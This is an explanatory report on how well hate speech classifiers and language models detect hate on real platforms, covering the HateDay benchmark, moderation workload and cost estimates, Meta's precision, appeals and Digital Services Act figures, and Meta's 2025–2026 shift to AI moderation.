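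Having a language model pick out likely examples before people label anything can save money. *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026) used GPT-5 this way to find enough examples of six forms of hostility. The researchers used the resulting posts only to test models, because a set chosen like this cannot show how common each form is.

Letting a model label the whole sample is cheaper still, but the resulting estimate of prevalence can be badly wrong. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a language model called Zephyr correctly estimated that 43.0% of a set of tweets were hateful, but only because its errors canceled out. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. These errors would not cancel out in a random sample, where hateful tweets are much rarer. With a true prevalence of 0.7%, the same error rates would produce an estimate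 of about 24%.

Human labels are not fully reliable either. All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of the HateDay tweets, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every tweet is neutral. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter*, extended the data to 540,000 tweets from the same day and reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50, ranging from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. The practice posts came from existing hate speech datasets, which probably contain more clear cases than a random sample. Some of the models' apparent errors on these tweets are therefore probably labeling errors.

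### How much hate there was

In HateDay, hate speech made up 0.2% of tweets from Kenya, 0.4% of those in English, 1.0% of those in German and 1.7% of those from India. Offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones in every sample, by factors ranging from 2.5 in French to 19 in Portuguese.

These figures include attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", which made up 66% of the hate in German. The 2026 follow-up instead applied Twitter's policy, which protected groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion and gender. Average prevalence was only 0.29% across the eight languages and 0.25% in German, probably largely because political attacks no longer counted.

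### Average precision

Tonneau and colleagues compared models by average precision, which measures how well a model ranks posts and does not require a threshold. To calculate it, a tester sorts the posts from the highest hate score to the lowest. For each hateful post, the tester finds the precision so far, which is the share of posts up to and including that one that are hateful. Average precision is the mean of these values. If a sample's only two hateful posts come first and fourth, the values are 1/1 and 2/4, and average precision is 75%. A perfect ranking scores 100%, while a random ranking scores about the same as the prevalence of hateful posts, which is 0.7% for HateDay.

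The team tested Perspective API, using its score for attacks on identity, along with popular open classifiers for each language and two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B. It ran the same models on academic hate speech datasets and on HateCheck's constructed sentences. Averaged over all models, languages and countries, the results were:

| Test data | Average precision |
|---|---|
| HateCheck | 87.2% |
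| Academic datasets | 40% |
| HateDay | 9.4% |

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to how many of a model's flags would be right on a real platform. The ninefold drop from HateCheck to HateDay could be due entirely to hate being rarer in real posts, so it doesn't mean the models became nine times worse at recognising hate. About 69% of the sentences in the English HateCheck are hateful, so a random ranking would score about 69% there. A classifier that catches 80% of hate and wrongly flags 5% of everything else would have a precision of 97% on HateCheck and 10% at HateDay's average prevalence. The HateDay figure is still more useful to platforms, because they have to deal with that rarity.

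The 9.4% also includes some weak models. An operator who chose the best model for each language or country would get about 20% on average.

### Differences between languages and countries

The best models averaged 23.1% for the five European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. The table gives results for Perspective, which was the best in every language except German, where an open classifier was the best at 19.3%.

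| Language | Academic datasets | HateDay | Margin of error (HateDay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 40.1% | 37.7% | ±6.0 |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 34.1% | ±6.2 |
| German | 53.6% | 18.8% | ±4.4 |
| Portuguese | 30.9% | 14.5% | ±6.9 |
| Indonesian | 65.5% | 11.1% | ±5.9 |
| Arabic | 18.7% | 10.2% | ±5.6 |
| English | 53% or 59% | 10.1% | ±3.5 |
| Turkish | 31.4% | 6.5% | ±3.8 |

(The paper gives two academic figures for English. Perspective did not officially support Turkish.)

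The advantage for European languages comes mostly from French and Spanish. English has the most labelled data of the eight languages, yet Perspective did no better on it than on Arabic or Indonesian. The drop in performance from academic data to real posts also varied widely. Perspective lost only about two points in French, while an open Indonesian classifier fell from 90.2% to 3.5%.

Average precision also makes performance look worse in languages with little hate, because a random ranking scores lower there. Perspective's 18.8% for German is about 19 times what chance would give, while its 11.1% for Indonesian is about 37 times. The language gap still matters to a platform that has to act on the flags, but it is weaker evidence that the models handle Indonesian less well.

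The best results by country were 42.9% for India, 30.9% for Nigeria, 12.3% for the United States and 9.1% for Kenya. The Nigerian result came from the *NaijaHate* project's classifier, which its developers had trained on Nigerian tweets. Perspective scored only 8.6% on the Nigerian sample. Local training data probably helped, but the comparison favours the Nigerian classifier because HateDay's annotation guidelines drew partly on the definition used to label that classifier's training data.

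### What the models got wrong

No model had a threshold that gave both precision and recall above 50% in any language or country. Offensive tweets caused much of this poor performance, making up an average of 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. In Arabic, English and Portuguese, they outnumbered hateful tweets among the very highest-scoring tweets.

Many of the neutral tweets with high scores mentioned hate without expressing it, such as one asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Some differed from a hateful statement by only a few letters, like "emigration is a catastrophy". Others were replies that nobody could judge without the rest of the conversation, such as "illegal migrants, they say it themselves".

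Tonneau and colleagues also looked at the hateful tweets outside the top 1% of scores. Political hate was over-represented among these in 10 of the 12 samples and gender-based hate in 7, while racial and religious hate were usually under-represented. Academic datasets contain relatively little political hate, so classifiers may not have learned to recognise it. Models did better where the groups covered by academic datasets resembled the groups attacked on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data had no significant relationship with performance.

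This is a good reason to check whom a dataset covers before making it bigger, though 12 data points cannot establish the cause. Differences in prevalence could also explain part of the correlation. Platform rules that do not protect political groups cannot be the main reason for the low scores. Under such rules, a classifier that ignores "Greens are vermin" is working correctly, but when the follow-up applied Twitter's narrower policy, the average precision of the best trained classifiers still ranged from only 2% in Turkish to 31% in French.

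HateDay's labels record whom a hateful tweet targets but not its author's race or dialect, so they cannot be used to test whether false alarms fall more heavily on speakers of African American English.

### How many posts people have to read

With so many false alarms, Tonneau and colleagues considered automatic removal too error-prone and calculated how much human review would be needed instead. The share of all posts that moderators must read is

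share reviewed = recall × prevalence / precision

In most of the languages and countries, moderators who read the highest-scoring 1% of tweets would find 20% to 40% of the hate. Reading the top 10% would raise this to between 70% and 90%, but only to 40% in Turkish. By comparison, a random 10% of tweets would contain about 10% of the hate.

Ten percent of one day's English tweets is 5.1 million. The follow-up assumed that a moderator can check 100 tweets an hour, or 800 in an eight-hour shift. Checking each tweet once would take about 6,400 moderators every day. At a prevalence of 0.4%, there would be about 204,000 hateful tweets that day. If the moderators found 80% of them, they would read about 31 tweets for each hateful one they found. In Kenya, 10% is only 19,300 tweets, enough work for 24 moderators.

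A platform can reduce moderators' work by concentrating on tweets that people see. In the follow-up, two thirds of hateful tweets had received no likes, replies or shares ten minutes after posting, and 11% of hateful tweets accounted for 80% of the engagement. Tonneau and colleagues simulated moderators who start with tweets that have both a high hate score and a lot of early engagement. Across all eight languages, they compared this approach with trying to find as many hateful tweets as possible. The costs are percentages of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

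| Goal | Checks per tweet | Moderators on duty each day | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 1 | 7,222 | 2.6% |
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 3 | 21,665 | 7.9% |
| Find 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 8,885 | 5.5% |
| Find 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 26,654 | 16.6% |

Preventing most engagement with hateful tweets costs about half as much as finding most of those tweets, but it leaves up many that few people have seen. A threatening reply may have no likes and still reach the person it threatens. The cost estimates include only wages, and the simulation assumes that moderators make the right decision before a tweet spreads. It also uses Perspective's scores, which were the best available in all eight languages, but Jigsaw will stop providing them at the end of 2026.

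### Other platforms and newer models

All these results come from one day on one platform and cover only text. The archive collected tweets about ten minutes after posting, so Twitter may already have removed a few. HateDay tested publicly available models, mostly as of August 2024. Platforms have private models and can use an author's history, the surrounding conversation and user reports, so their systems may do better.

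HateDay is also a weak test of language models. The Llama and Aya models it tested were small and had only a short prompt, with no training for the task. The team asked each model three times whether a tweet was hateful and used the share of "hateful" answers as its score. Four possible scores are too few to rank 20,000 tweets well. Trained classifiers beat both language models in almost every comparison, but that is little evidence of what a larger model could do.

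The follow-up tested a much larger model, GPT-5.1, on the random samples. It achieved high recall only with very low precision. The prompt may partly explain the low precision. It described hate speech as often including "subtle or implicit negativity" toward a group, while the annotators' definition covered direct attacks and the promotion of violence. Some posts counted as false positives may therefore have fit the description in the prompt.

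No published study appears to have tested a newer large model on a random sample of posts. Researchers still mostly use benchmarks. *PersonaHate* (November 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with other models on four existing datasets. A small classifier trained on artificial posts came within 1.1 F1 points of Claude, but on a random sample even a slight difference in false positive rates could make that gap much larger.

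## Evidence from platforms' own moderation

A platform has data on how many people saw each post, which posts its systems removed, who appealed and whether the appeal succeeded. Outside researchers have to estimate these things or can't see them at all. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is a useful case because it narrowed its hate speech rules and cut back its automatic enforcement in January 2025, and has published figures from before and after.

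### How much hate people see

Meta defines prevalence as a share of views, whereas Tonneau and colleagues counted posts. According to Meta's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020), the company estimates prevalence by sampling content people saw on Facebook and sending it to reviewers in different languages and regions. The estimate for July to September 2020 was 0.10% to 0.11% of views. A year later, Rosen reported 0.05% and called prevalence the most important measure.

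Counting views, like focusing on engagement, gives little weight to abuse that only its target and a few others see. The average also doesn't show who sees the hate. If one group accounts for 5% of all views and sees hate in 60 of every 10,000 views, everyone else could see it in only about 2 of every 10,000, and the average would still be 5 per 10,000.

Prevalence can also change when the rules or the reviewers' training change, even if the amount of abuse doesn't. Once Meta allowed users to call gay people mentally ill, those posts stopped counting as violations, so prevalence could fall without anyone seeing fewer of them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes apparent rises in nudity, graphic violence and bullying largely to better training and new review procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples.

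Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence from the next report. If similar models remove hate speech and measure what remains, a coded insult that they don't recognise will stay up and be missing from the estimate.

### Checking the removals

Prevalence covers the hate that Meta leaves up. For wrongful removals, the company now publishes its precision. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes the method. Reviewers label a sample of removed content again, and Meta calculates what share of it really broke the rules. A second person may check the label, and a third settles any disagreement. (The page's own example gets precision the wrong way round, taking 98% to mean that 9,800 of every 10,000 removed items were "incorrectly identified".)

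In the third quarter of 2025, precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) shows that precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026.

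These are global averages across all of Meta's rules, with no separate figures for hate speech, individual languages or groups of users. Hate speech has little influence on such an average. In the European Union, it accounted for 3.9% of the posts Facebook removed in the first half of 2025, while spam accounted for 46%. With that mix, overall precision would still be 91% if half of the hate speech removals were wrong and 93% of the other removals were right.

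Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. This figure is much less informative because Meta removed under 1% of all posts, so the figure would have been below 1% even if every removal had been wrong.

Relabelling also can't reveal mistakes that the reviewers share, such as reading a reclaimed slur as an attack.

Meta also tests new classifiers before they can remove anything, according to its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). A new classifier first runs silently on current posts, logging what it would have done, and human reviewers check those decisions. After launch, Meta monitors how many posts the classifier acts on and how many appeals succeed, and may investigate if the numbers look abnormal. Meta doesn't give the results of the silent tests, though outsiders would learn a lot from them, especially if they were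 broken down by dialect or target group.

### Appeals and reversals

The same European report does contain figures on hate speech appeals. The table covers Facebook posts in the EU from January to June 2025.

| Action | Posts affected | Complaints | Reversed after complaint | Share of complaints that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed for hateful conduct | 923,388 | 197,216 | 22,804 | 12% |
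| Demoted for hateful conduct | 48,115 | 9,516 | 4,358 | 46% |
| Removed for nudity or sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 396,344 | 218,366 | 55% |
| All removals | 23,800,120 | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 35% |

(The percentages are approximate, because some complaints and reversals concern posts from earlier periods.)

Complaints about hate speech removals succeeded less often than those in any of the other 13 categories that Meta lists. These removals may have been unusually accurate, because human reviewers had a larger part in them than in most others. Automation made only 49% of hate speech removals, compared with 81% of removals overall. But complaints may also have failed because second reviewers repeated mistakes. Deciding whether a post is hateful takes more judgment than deciding whether it shows a naked person, and a second reviewer who lacks the context will probably repeat the first one's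 decision.

The contrast with demotion is easier to interpret. Facebook demotes the posts it is less sure about, so more of those decisions should turn out to be wrong. Nearly all of the hate speech demotions were automatic.

Successful appeals are a misleading measure of wrongful removals, mainly because most people never appeal. Facebook reversed 2.5% of its hate speech removals on appeal. If the removals nobody appealed were mistaken as often as the appealed ones were reversed, about 107,000 removals would have been mistakes, almost five times the number reversed. The true figure could be lower, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal, or higher, if reviewers wrongly rejected many appeals.

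Differences in how often users appeal can distort measurements of bias. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts from each of two groups, and 1,000 of each group's removals are mistakes. In the first group, 30% of the wronged users appeal, but in the second only 10% do, perhaps because they don't expect anyone to listen. Even if all these appeals succeed, the platform will reverse 3% of the first group's removals and 1% of the second's, so it will seem to treat the second group better.

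Platforms can also affect how many people appeal. The European Commission has provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram put "confusing" obstacles in the way of users who want to challenge moderation decisions, as Techyes reported. Meta can contest the finding. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* uses appeals to check a sudden rise in removals. If the extra removals are mistakes, both appeals and successful appeals should rise too. This is sounder than treating the reversal rate as an error rate, but it still assumes that people's willingness to appeal hasn't changed.

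Users can also complain that Facebook left a post up. They did so 1.9 million times in the same six months, and Facebook then removed 190,252 posts, about 10%. It doesn't state how many of these were hateful. "Trusted flaggers", organisations that national regulators have approved to report illegal content, sent Facebook 79 notices about hate speech, and 60 led to a removal for breaking the company's rules. Facebook's systems had evidently missed most of what these organisations found, but 79 notices are far too few to estimate how much the systems miss in general.

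### What the Digital Services Act requires

Meta publishes these figures because of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Article 15, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, requires platforms to report the number of complaints, the reasons for them, the decisions, the median time taken and the number of reversals. Platforms must also describe the purposes of automated moderation and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Under Article 42, Meta also breaks down its accuracy indicator by official EU language.

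The Digital Services Act does not define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* that the literal meaning, the share of all decisions that are correct, is unsuitable when one category is rare. If 0.7% of posts are hateful, a system that never flags anything is 99.3% accurate. The law also does not specify which posts a platform should test its system on or who decides the correct labels.

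Meta chose to report the automation overturn rate, the share of automatic actions that it later reversed. The company acknowledges that some reversals don't correct errors and some errors are never reversed, but considers the rate a rough guide. The rate has the same weakness as appeals, and it can't measure how much hate speech automated systems miss.

The overturn rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together, but for Facebook posts it was higher in all 24 languages, ranging from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The overall rate is probably lower because it also counts other automatic actions, including account closures. Facebook automatically closed 105 million accounts in the EU in those six months, mostly under its account integrity rules, and restored relatively few of them. Readers who see only the overall rate would therefore greatly underestimate how often Facebook reverses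 automatic decisions about posts.

The differences between languages are harder to explain. The rate was 23.1% in Italian and 6.0% in Romanian. Facebook's systems may be worse at Italian, but Italians may also appeal more, or post more of the kinds of content that Facebook tends to restore. Meta does not split the language figures by rule, so they can't show how well it moderates hate speech in either language.

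A user who loses an appeal to a platform can take the case to an independent body that the law provides for. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes one such body, which hears disputes about posts that six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, either removed or left up. Its decisions give a second opinion from people who don't work for the platform, but only on cases that someone chose to pursue.

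### Meta's changes in January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and relaxed it considerably. Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025) reports that users could now call ethnic groups "filth", compare women to household objects, call for the exclusion of gay people from certain professions and refer to a transgender person as "it". Slurs, Blackface and Holocaust denial remained against the rules (Fortune, 2025). *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) notes that the company also deleted its statement that hate speech creates intimidation and exclusion, along with every mention of the offline violence it might cause.

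Meta also changed its enforcement, focusing automated systems on illegal content and the most severe harms, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud, instead of using them to look for every kind of violation. It planned to rely more on user reports for less severe violations.

Meta's stated reasons were that its automated systems were making too many mistakes and that its rules prohibited opinions people could express "on TV or the floor of Congress". The first concerns classifier errors, and the second concerns the definition of hate speech. Many of Meta's critics accepted the first reason, and a company can do so without changing its definition.

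The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) initially welcomed the announcement, encouraged that Meta had admitted the mistakes of automated flagging, some of which had recently led to heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. When it learned of the rule changes two days later, it condemned them. EFF asked why, if the new standard was whatever people may say in Congress, Meta was applying it so selectively, particularly to speech against LGBTQ+ people.

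Other critics worried more about what would stay up. Experts told Axios that the changes could lead to violence and chill speech, presumably that of the people under attack. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) estimated that Meta could stop enforcement in 97% of key areas, including hate speech, under its new approach. Enforcement did not stop. In the EU, automated systems removed 453,083 Facebook posts for hateful conduct in the following six months.

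### The official figures afterwards

Removals fell in the first quarter of 2025, when Facebook acted on 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct, its lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta emphasised the drop in enforcement mistakes, which its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put at more than 75% in the United States by August.

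Social Media Today objected that a company that removes far fewer posts will make fewer mistakes. If a platform removes 10 million posts and is wrong about 10% of them, it makes a million mistakes. If it then removes only 2.5 million at the same error rate, it makes 75% fewer mistakes without becoming any more accurate. This still benefits the users whose 750,000 legitimate posts stay up, but it also leaves up 6.75 million posts that break the platform's rules.

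The precision figures are better evidence of accuracy because they don't rise or fall merely with the number of removals. They improved between late 2025 and mid-2026, mostly on Instagram, although a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in the fourth quarter of 2025. Meta first published the figures for the third quarter of 2025, so they can't show whether the January 2025 changes made removals more accurate.

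In its reports for late 2025 and the first half of 2026, Meta describes the prevalence of violating content as stable in most areas and doesn't list hateful conduct among the exceptions. This is some evidence that cutting automatic enforcement did less damage than critics feared, but it is weak because newly permitted posts no longer count as violations. Meta could settle whether people saw more hate by having reviewers label one sample of views under both the old rules and the new ones.

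Comparing hate speech figures from different reports is difficult even when they all come from Meta.

| Source | What it covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Facebook worldwide, July to September 2020 | 0.10% to 0.11% of views |
| Rosen | Facebook worldwide, 2021 | About 0.05% of views |
| Engadget | Facebook worldwide, January to March 2025 | 3.4 million posts acted on |
| Meta | Facebook in the EU, January to June 2025 | 923,388 posts removed |

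The first two figures measure what people saw, under rules that Meta has since relaxed. The other two count Meta's actions on posts, which can be milder than removal, and cover different periods and areas. Fewer actions could mean less hate, looser rules or less effort by Meta to find it. At least the last two were true in early 2025. Those two changes may also explain a much larger fall on Instagram. The Danish report *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* cites an analysis by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta cut moderation of all kinds on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025.

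Meta also publishes a proactive rate for hateful conduct, which is the percentage of posts it acted on that it found before users reported them. Social Media Today reported that this rate fell significantly in the third quarter of 2025, as one would expect after the change in enforcement. The rate can be high even when detection is poor, because it excludes hateful posts that nobody notices. If Meta finds and acts on 95 hateful posts, acts on 5 more after users report them, and another 900 go unnoticed, the rate is 95%.

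### Language models in place of reviewers

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside companies for human review. It promised to do so only where the new systems consistently performed better than existing methods. People would continue to make the most critical decisions, such as those on appeals against the loss of an account.

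The early results in the announcement were impressive but did not concern hate speech. The systems caught 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had found, and twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Recognising a fake login page is quite different from judging whether a gay man is using a slur about himself. Meta also said that the systems could adapt to regional slang and code words and that they worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages for its earlier systems, but it gave no error rates for any language.

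By June, language models handled about half of the review requests at Meta that had previously gone to people, and the company was aiming for at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises reporting by the Financial Times, adds that Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the reason and pointed to quality, citing tests in which the models made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations.

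In November, Meta gave the Guardian the same two percentages and called them the results of its "latest tests". Both were averages, and Meta did not break down the models' performance by language, social group or type of violation in either the March announcement or the November statement. The models could therefore do better on average but make more mistakes on some users' posts. For example, human reviewers might make 100 mistakes, 80 on English posts and 20 on posts in other languages. If the models made 60 and 27 respectively, they would make 13% fewer mistakes overall but 35% more outside English.

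*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises what Meta employees told the Guardian. They said the AI systems often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. They also said that some of the remaining teams had only half their former staff, and that users had more trouble getting mistakes corrected. These employees presumably see more of the cases that go wrong than of those that go right, and some have watched colleagues lose their jobs to the systems they are criticising. They can't say how common the failures are, but the errors they describe are the kind that wouldn't show up in Meta's averages.

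Meta's older figures neither confirm nor refute their account. In the European data from early 2025, English had an overturn rate of 10.7%, while 11 languages had higher rates and 12 had lower ones. But these figures predate most of the change to language models, and if it has become harder to reach a person who can reverse a decision, a low overturn rate could now reflect uncorrected errors. Public models tested on random samples of tweets also performed unevenly across languages, with no clear advantage for English.

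Several well-known accounts were wrongly restricted in autumn 2026. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) describes how Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. In Brazil, President Lula's campaign complained that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of his posts during the election. Meta blamed technical errors and denied favouring his opponent. These users were prominent enough to get the attention of a court or a newspaper. None of the cases involved hate speech, so they are evidence about automation in general, but they illustrate a harm that precision doesn't measure, because it counts every mistaken removal equally, however important the post or its timing.

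### The Oversight Board's inquiry

Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions, and the Board has seen more of Meta's new system than other outsiders have. On 1 October 2026, the Board announced an inquiry into how companies should use language models for moderation, which will draw on its early, confidential access to that system. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board asks for comments on how these models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, how the models perform in languages with little training data, and how companies should test them and explain their decisions.

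The Board had welcomed Meta's plans in March as a chance to reduce wrongful removals, give users better explanations and spare reviewers some of the worst material. It also warned about bias, invented answers and trouble with sarcasm and coded language, and called for independent oversight and data that would allow accurate assessments. With confidential access, the Board may be able to check whether Meta's 13% figure holds for hate speech, or for Arabic. Unless it can publish its findings, others will have to trust them without being able to check them, a problem that independent audits were supposed to avoid.

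CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, responded with evidence of content that moderation misses. One of its examples is an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with a caption that combines "6 million" with a juice box emoji. The emoji stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". CyberWell also wants moderation to cover comments, usernames and audio, and to treat accounts with large followings as strictly as other accounts.

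EFF prioritises transparency and the chance to correct mistakes. It discussed Meta's promise of more appeals staff while arguing that sincere reforms can protect both free expression and marginalised users. In July 2026, York and McSherry argued in the second part of their EFF article that accountability has to keep pace with automation. They began with an error rate for Meta's terrorism classifiers that the public had learned only from a whistleblower.

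The two groups have some common ground, since EFF opposes hateful anti-trans content on Meta's platforms and CyberWell asks for better detection that also protects free expression. But they would measure success differently. CyberWell's evidence is about recall, and a company could address much of it with a model that recognises more codes. EFF's demands apply even to a very good model, because people affected by its mistakes still need an explanation and someone to appeal to. A model that treated every juice box emoji as antisemitic would catch the Auschwitz video, but it would also flag parents' posts about school lunches.
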